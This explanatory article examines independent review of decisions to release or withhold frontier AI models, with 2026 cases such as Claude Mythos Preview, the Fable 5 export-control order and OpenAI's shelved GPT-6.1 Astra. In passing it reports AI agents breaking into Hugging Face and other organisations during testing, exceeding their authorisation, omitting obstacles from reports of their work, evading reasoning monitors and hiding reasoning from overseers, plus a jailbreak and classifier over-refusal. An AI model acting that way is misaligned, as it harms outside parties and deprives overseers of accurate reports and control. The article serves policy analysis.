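# Independent review, after the fact, of decisions to release or withhold frontier AI systems

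## What release decisions are and what review after the fact means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its scores on broad capability tests are no more than a year behind the best. Once a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has trained such a model, the company usually decides who may use it, though since 2026 the US government has sometimes taken part in the decision. Either can wrongly release a model or wrongly withhold one.

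Independent review after the fact is the idea that an impartial outside body should examine past decisions to release or withhold frontier AI systems, and provide a remedy when it finds a mistake. The idea has no standard version. Some supporters want a reviewer with binding power, while others want companies to set one up voluntarily. Critics would rather check models before release, or leave disputes to courts and legislatures.

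### From open weights to internal use

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model, so the forms of release differ mainly in who gets the file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four positions on that scale matter most in disputes about frontier models.

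With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Outside researchers can then study the model closely, but users can also disable its safety controls, and the developer can see little of what they do. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other software), and the developer can log those requests, limit their rate and cut a user off.

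Restricted access limits a model to users whom the developer or a government has selected, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Selection works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because people who download weights can pass them on. The weights of a hosted model can still leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The most closed option is internal use only, where nobody outside the company can use the model and outsiders may not know that it exists.

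Release also differs from access in practice, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release*. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but they estimate that running even a compressed version on one's own machines required at least $200,000 worth of processors. A university without that money can download the model but can't run it on its own hardware.

A company that withholds a model from the public usually still uses it internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Models used this way often have fewer safeguards than those offered to customers. Companies run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model write code on company servers or launch the training of other models. Kwon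 and Casper add that internal use affects everything the public later gets, because a company that uses its best model for AI research is shaping its next products out of public view.

Some models are used internally before release, and others are only ever used internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a text updated in 2026, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been in internal use before the public could try them. In law and policy, "deployment" can also mean more than release. Brundage and colleagues count a company as deploying a system when it makes the system available for economically relevant use by internal or external parties. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the legal texts it examined, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial launch. A developer that decides not to release a model can therefore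 still use it, and a reviewer who looks only at what outsiders were denied would miss the decision about internal use.

### Two ways to be wrong

The table sets the decision against what would have been the better choice. The examples are invented.

| | Release was the better choice | Holding back was the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases | Right release: a company opens a model to the public, and small firms use it to repair flaws in their own software. | Wrong release: a company publishes the weights of a model that lets amateurs break into hospital networks. |
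| The developer holds back | Wrong refusal: a company denies a model to hospital security staff, who would have used it safely to close holes that intruders later find. | Right refusal: a company keeps internal a model that would have taught amateurs to break into hospital networks. |

Restricted access can produce both errors at once, if the company admits a careless user and turns away a careful one.

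Wrongly releasing a model and wrongly withholding one leave different evidence. When a released model does harm, there is usually a victim, and other people have reasons to investigate. Kwon and Casper list users who report problems, researchers, the press and competitors. Some laws also require such harm to be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a listed harm, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and sets a reporting deadline of between 2 and 15 days. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also covers some dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring. The AI Incident Database, a public collection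 of cases, includes near misses.

None of those definitions obviously covers the hospital that never got the tool, because each requires an event in which a system did something or nearly did. Sidhu and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it is hard to avoid from the wording. The loss from withholding a model consists of things that did not happen, such as the discovery of a flaw. Measuring it requires estimating what people would have done with the model, and the company's own staff may be the only ones who know the model well enough to try. Solaiman did list reduced opportunities for groups without access among the possible harms of AI systems, and classed this harm with the more abstract ones.

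Harm from releasing a model tends to be easier to see than harm from withholding one, but there are exceptions. Applicants know when the company turns them down, and customers who lose access notice the same day. Harm from a release can stay hidden when it is spread thinly over many people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. And if a withheld model does damage inside the company, outsiders may never hear of it.

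A decision-maker who expects blame only for visible harm has a reason to withhold systems too often. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to operate on the sick. Commercial pressure favors release. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who must judge whether their own systems are too risky to release while competing on speed and market position. The two pressures may not cancel out, and which is stronger may differ between companies and from year to year.

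### The four parts of a review

Review after the fact needs a decision to examine, an independent reviewer, a standard to judge by, and a remedy. This list is inferred from how courts, ombudsmen and similar bodies work, and no AI proposal sets it out in this form.

Some decisions to release or withhold a model are hard to identify. A release has a date and usually an announcement, and a refusal to an applicant may be recorded in a letter, but a company that simply keeps a model to itself may leave no record. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is only the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. They would have companies record, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. It can also be unclear who has standing, the right to bring a complaint before a reviewer. A rejected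 applicant is an obvious candidate, but when a company withholds a model from everyone, nobody has a better claim to complain than anybody else. A review body that waits for complaints might never review such a decision unless its rules let it open cases itself or hear groups that speak for the public.

Independence means that the reviewer neither made the decision nor depends on whoever did. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing for it by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension.

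The standard might come from a statute, the company's own published safety policy, or a general idea of reasonable care. How far the reviewer defers to the original decision-maker is a separate choice, which lawyers call the standard of review. A deferential reviewer asks whether a reasonable company could have refused access on the evidence it had. A reviewer who shows no deference asks what it would have decided in the company's place, so it may reject a refusal that a deferential reviewer would uphold.

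Reviewers must also choose whether to judge the decision or its outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision by whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left its critics alone. Under this approach, a release is defensible if it was careful and indefensible if it was reckless, however it turned out. Reviewers who know the outcome may find this hard because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been foreseeable.

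A reviewer who finds that a company wrongly refused access might tell it to grant access, reconsider, or at least give reasons. If the company wrongly released a system, the reviewer might call for it to suspend a hosted service, tighten the conditions of use, or pay compensation. The reviewer can do little about copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

### How review differs from neighbouring practices

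Several existing practices resemble review after the fact, and people who call for "independent oversight" often don't distinguish between them. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The frontier audits they propose would look at how companies make safety decisions, and a new release could trigger one, so an audit may cover much of the same ground as a review. But an audit only provides assurance. If an auditor reports that a company broke its own rules when it turned an applicant away, the report does not give the applicant access to the model.

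Internal audit is even further from independent review after the fact. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports to the company's own board and can examine, among many other things, the checkpoints a model must pass before release. The board then decides whether to change anything.

Model evaluation measures what a model can do but does not assess the decision to release or withhold it. For example, a test may show what share of the flaws in a software sample a model can find. Two companies could see the same score and reasonably decide differently. One might release the model because its customers are hospitals with their own security staff, while the other might withhold it because it publishes its models' weights.

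Incident investigation begins after a harm, an attack or a breach of the rules. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the task as reconstructing what the system did, why it did it and who is responsible. It follows one incident from the perspectives of the model's developer, the firm that deployed it and an outside regulator, who can reach different conclusions because they have access to different information. Such an investigation may give a reviewer the best evidence about a wrong release, but a wrong decision to withhold a system leaves no incident to investigate.

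Pre-release approval differs from review after the fact in its timing, and it requires the power to block a release, which not every pre-release check has. Under the US executive order of 2026, developers of certain frontier models may voluntarily give the government limited access for a short period before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that such an arrangement lets the two sides exchange information, but that accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to assess conduct. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is sound. Even an approval system with full power to block releases would miss decisions to withhold a model, because a company that withholds a model has no need to seek approval.

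### Recommendation, binding decision, enforceable remedy

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and Rosenbacke and colleagues have since applied the idea to AI companies.

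Under Bovens's definition, a company that publishes a long document on why it withheld a model has been transparent but not held to account, because no particular forum can question it. Answering a panel's questions is not enough either if the company knows that nothing can follow from its answers. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He nevertheless chose the milder word "consequences" for his definition, because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in obtaining redress.

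The consequences of a review body's finding vary in strength. Suppose a university laboratory asks for access to a restricted model, the company refuses, and a review body finds the refusal unjustified. If the body can only make a recommendation, the company may decline to follow it. If the company has agreed in advance to follow the body's findings, or a law obliges it to, the finding is a binding decision. If a court or public authority can compel the company to grant access or pay compensation for having refused it, the laboratory has an enforceable remedy. Otherwise the remedy is voluntary, meaning the laboratory receives it only if the company chooses to provide it.

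A decision can be binding without being enforceable. Suppose the company has publicly pledged to follow the review body's decisions, in a charter that it wrote and can amend. If the body rules for the laboratory and the company refuses to comply, the company has broken a public promise. The laboratory may still have no legal claim, because it was never a party to the charter and no statute requires the company to follow it.

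A contract narrows the gap, since a party to it can usually sue. But it binds only those who sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory that stands to lose years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could make participation a condition of doing business with them, and they conclude that lasting oversight will need a statute.

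The weaker forms can still be useful. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce what they suggest, but most report to a minister or to parliament, which can put pressure on the agency. He calls this "diagonal" accountability, in which the forum has little power of its own and relies on that of another institution. A review body that an AI company sets up for itself has no such backing unless legislators or regulators decide to take up its findings.

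## Decisions to release or withhold frontier models, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to generate disinformation. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers thought this a wise precaution, while others accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released the model in stages and had released all of it by November. RubicOnline (2026) notes that the feared harm never occurred.

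### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Seven years later, Anthropic made a similar decision with far more evidence. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to organisations it had chosen, because of the model's skill at breaking into software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser during testing. It reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a working demonstration attack at the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases.

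One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, into an attack that takes complete control of a machine, and it did so without human help. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. According to Axios, the new model could find tens of thousands.

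All of this came from Anthropic's own tests. Outsiders could check some of it. OpenBSD's maintainers, for example, can confirm a bug in their own code. Outsiders could less easily check Anthropic's conclusion that the danger of a general release outweighed any good the excluded users would have done with the model.

More than 40 organisations received access so they could scan and repair their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic would share the findings. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, instead describes an initial group of 20 that grew to 150.

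The arrangement was meant to give defenders a head start. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities within six to 18 months, and defenders could use that time to fix vulnerabilities. Organisations outside the group would benefit indirectly when a partner repaired widely used software. But a firm that had its own unusual code and was not on the list had to wait, and nobody seems to have estimated how much harm the wait caused.

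Anthropic may not have refused anything. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had been testing the model internally and with an even smaller group, and it chose the limited launch after hearing their feedback. Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect civilian networks. But no outside body is known to have reviewed afterwards whether the company had set the right limits on access or chosen its partners fairly.

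The decision had consequences for policy and for Anthropic's own work. Forrest treats Mythos Preview as part of the background to the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. Anthropic spent the spring on safeguards that would let it offer a model this strong to the public.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who used export-control law to forbid it to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff, without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, adds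 that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic reportedly had about ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for all users.

Lutnick's letter contained little evidence. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters reporting in the Miami Herald (2026), but did not explain what had made the danger pressing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) protested the same evening that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

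The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, anything the order took away from attackers was easily available elsewhere.

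Anthropic chose those tests and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 100 cybersecurity leaders outside the company made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

Officials gave a different account. A senior White House official said anonymously that the government had turned to export controls as a last resort, after begging Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Officials have not published that evaluation, so outsiders have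 test results only from Anthropic's side.

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, Anthropic sets them to block many probably harmless ones too, and calls this extra band a safety margin. Some jailbreaks only unlock requests within this margin, where the answers would do little damage. Others unlock one harmful behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed the Amazon technique in the mildest group, but still trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time.

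As a result, the model refused more requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users said the model performed worse after it came back. A dispute over whether the model should have been released thus ended with the company wrongly refusing more legitimate requests, and no outside body was likely to count these small errors.

A reviewer would want to look into Anthropic's report that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's paraphrase of CAISI's opinion. If it is accurate, one office of the department thought highly of the same safeguards that had worried another office enough to close the service.

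Lutnick relaxed the order in two letters. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to Anthropic's own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026, Deutsche Welle), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

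In the 30 June letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the department also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, though some accounts give 19 because they count to the day service resumed. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners when the controls ended.

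Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It would give government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for their work. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could discover the technique. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since other models could do the same. No agreed scale existed in June, so, as Anthropic pointed out, governments had no common standard for when to act.

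Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic spoke of recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Defenders in allied countries lost a tool, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the service a "kill switch". The law firm Spencer Fane observes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that commercial customers had no notice of the order and no say in its terms. The firm had a client in the matter, but other accounts of how the order was made support this.

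That client, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, came closest to obtaining a review. It sued the government on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful or sensible.

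Members of Congress also asked about the order. A letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called it a significant new use of export controls. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order and said this kind of letter did not need such a review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler had to explain the decision in public, which is part of accountability as Bovens defines it, but the hearing could not reopen it or compensate a customer.

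Neither of Lutnick's letters offered an appeal. One reason to want a neutral reviewer was that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in litigation. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but an impartial body with access to both sides' evidence could have investigated whether it did. It could also have checked whether the Amazon findings were as minor as Anthropic claimed.

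### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI faced the same concern before it launched GPT-5.6. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

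OpenAI agreed, and announced the limited release on 26 June. Altman wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", in a post that TechCentral quotes from Reuters. The company warned that the process would keep the model from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who could use it well, and did not want the arrangement to become permanent.

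The decision was formally OpenAI's, since officials had made a request and the June executive order set up only a voluntary framework. But the request reached OpenAI's staff twelve days after the Commerce Department forced a competitor to shut down two products. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path. A company that hears this may feel it has little choice, and Spencer Fane calls the framework coercive in practice.

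OpenAI shared the names of its partners with the government but did not publish them. A security firm that did not get access would have found it hard to learn whether OpenAI had never proposed it or an official had removed it, and so would not have known whose decision to challenge. The government cited cybersecurity as its general concern but gave no public evidence about this particular model. No outside body is known to have examined the selection.

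The restriction appears to have been short. OpenAI expected wider access within weeks, and by early September, when it was comparing its next flagship with GPT-5.6, users of its coding product already had the older model. The restriction had a longer-lasting effect on expectations. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), OpenAI presented the limited launch as a step towards a repeatable process for future models.

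### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the next two decisions. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI would still release the model broadly, but at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber functions.

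The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. In April Anthropic had responded to a similar worry by withholding a whole model from the public. OpenAI withheld only some of its model's capabilities, much as Anthropic had done in June when it offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a few. Most users lose less under this approach, and the losses fall mainly on security workers outside the trusted group, who have the best use for the withheld capabilities.

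OpenAI published a good deal of evidence about Astra. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, it built an evaluation of whether a model given a very hard task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's previous model did so in 48 per cent of cases when running without the usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The contents of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also list evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation. The card is dated the day of the launch, so these evaluations tested the model before release and did not review the decision to release it.

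A later reviewer judging that choice by the company's own rules would first have to establish which rules applied. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. When a company revises a policy while a decision under it is pending, even if it has good reasons, a reviewer needs to see both versions and know who approved the change.

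On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never released to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that a model that respects limits more strictly may also give up too easily on difficult tasks, and that GPT-6.1 was less prone to give up than earlier models. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced systems because agents had exceeded their instructions, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* for the Associated Press.

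Several researchers supported OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but still wanted outside review. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought OpenAI was right, but noted that the information released so far did not show how likely this particular model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI's caution was warranted.

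Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced it together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that the two models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some of the monitoring that reads a model's written reasoning.

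Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may well have improved on GPT-6.1, and the two findings may measure different things. A reviewer with both sets of results could establish whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or lowered its standard. Without those results, customers know only that they waited seven weeks for an upgrade and that OpenAI was eventually satisfied.

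OpenAI resumed training after cutting its models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also introduced a system called Control Room, which Inc. Russia describes as a way to track and quickly stop the computing jobs that models run internally.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the strongest models are never considered for release. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, longer autonomous work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By that account, nobody decided to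 withhold Model 2 and no applicant was refused access to it. Even so, Anthropic's staff had daily use of a stronger model than anyone outside the company had.

By November staff at the companies were arguing about whether this should become the norm. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their most powerful unreleased models could safely be released to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can teach it to cheat on tests and get round restrictions. The second is that the most advanced internal systems were increasingly concealing their reasoning, sometimes offering explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring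 them.

Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Business Today reports that one intermediate idea was to offer the systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. It also mentions fears that executives might put commercial interests ahead of safety.

These anonymous accounts come from more than two dozen people, a small part of two large workforces. They are still hard to dismiss, because the companies' replies did not contradict them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow its work or delay a release even at a commercial cost.

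Anthropic gives a fair warning in its reply against assuming that withholding a model is the cautious choice. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and so did the intrusions into outside organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July. These incidents harmed people who were not customers.

People outside the companies cannot yet weigh the employees' fears against the companies' assurances, because the details of the unreleased models are private. In response to the report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

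The table groups the cases by who made the decision. GPT-5.6 is listed under government because officials asked for the limits, although OpenAI could formally have declined.

| Decided by | Decision | Stated grounds | Who bore the cost | Outside examination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Withheld the full GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Risk of disinformation | Researchers and users who had to wait | Public debate only |
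| Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, April 2026 | Its own tests of the model's hacking skill | Defenders outside the group | None known |
| Anthropic | Kept Model 2 internal, disclosed August 2026 | An exploratory version, not meant for release | Possible users, whom nobody can name | None known |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest cyber functions, September 2026 | "Critical" level under its own framework | Defenders outside the tester group | None known; outside testers had evaluated the model before launch |
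| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding its authorisation and reporting its work poorly | Customers, until GPT-6.2 in November | None known; researchers called for independent oversight |
| **Government** | | | | |
| Commerce Department | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, after a jailbreak report | Customers worldwide, and Anthropic | A lawsuit that ended without a ruling, and questions in Congress |
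| White House offices, with OpenAI's agreement | Staggered the release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | Customers without approval | None known |

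## The case for a body with binding power over both releases and refusals

The companies that decided who could use frontier models in 2026 all had a stake in the outcome. A company earns money from a model it releases, and may gain a reputation for caution or keep a better tool for its own staff by withholding one. Fortune (2026) published the complaint that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing a safety test. By comparison, Boeing would not be the sole judge of whether an aircraft with a structural fault was ready to fly.

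Most of the people harmed by a company's mistake are outside the company. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* makes this argument about Project Glasswing and the limited launch of Claude Mythos Preview. The essay accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and that it made sense to let the largest software vendors patch first. But a company with limited staff and expertise will miss things, and if it misses a flaw in hospital or power grid systems, the mistake harms "people who never had a say".

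The essay also gives a technical reason to worry about who was left out. Language models do best on the kinds of software they saw most in training, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably weaker on medical device firmware or regional banking software, but an attacker who knows one of those fields could compensate for that weakness. Defenders with the same specialist knowledge would need access too, and fifty large companies cannot replace them.

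Governments can also have a stake in whether a system is released. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and that officials could use such controls to discipline companies they dislike. It recommends stronger cyber defences and open models.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* comes closer to proposing a review body. Its author, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, wants a "third way" independent of both companies and states, made up of oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and other institutions. The boards would make binding decisions, choose their own members and get funding from more than one company.

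None of these writers proposes a body that could overturn both a release and a refusal. That proposal is reconstructed here, and the argument for joining the two powers is partly inferred from their work and that of others.

### Why the same body should hear both

Most proposals for overseeing frontier AI deal only with the dangers of building and releasing it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls for a regulator that could pause a deployment, but it would act only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026)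 finds that US laws and bills on independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risk. A hospital that could not get a model would have little basis for a complaint under any of these arrangements.

Suppose an AI company is considering an application for access from a firm that protects hospital networks. Its staff estimate that access would prevent ten break-ins and carry a one-in-ten chance of causing one. On those estimates, the company should grant access. But if a reviewer can penalise it for causing a break-in and nobody can question it about the ten it could have prevented, the company is safer refusing. If the reviewer also hears complaints about refusals, the company has a reason to consider the break-ins that access would prevent.

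Commercial pressure may already discourage needless refusals of general release, where millions of customers are at stake, so a reviewer who looked only at releases might be enough to correct for that pressure. That argument is less convincing when access is restricted. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's participants free usage, so adding a small partner could cost the company money, and vetting the partner would take time.

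A body that heard only rejected applicants would have the opposite fault of pushing companies towards saying yes. The closest earlier proposal tried to weigh the risks of both granting and refusing access in each case. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggested a board to consider researchers' requests for access to large models. At least three members, including the developer, would judge each request on its scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm. The developer could reject the board's recommendation, but the wider research community would know that it had.

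Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to change developers' minds in some cases, but they gave the board no way to change a decision when the developer was not persuaded. Their process also covered only research access and took place before the developer had decided.

### A written record and the power to stop

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a more detailed procedure with three stages. A laboratory can complete the first alone, by recording its decisions and publishing who holds which powers. The second needs a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions, and the third needs a law. They ask only for the first stage now and leave the binding parts for later.

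Before acting, a company would record who decided, who objected, and whether it could still stop or undo the decision. Staff would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

A bad enough outcome or a credible sign that the process had failed would trigger a public review. The second trigger could matter for refusals, which seldom produce a visible disaster, because someone might still be able to show that a company had ignored its own staff's evidence for granting access.

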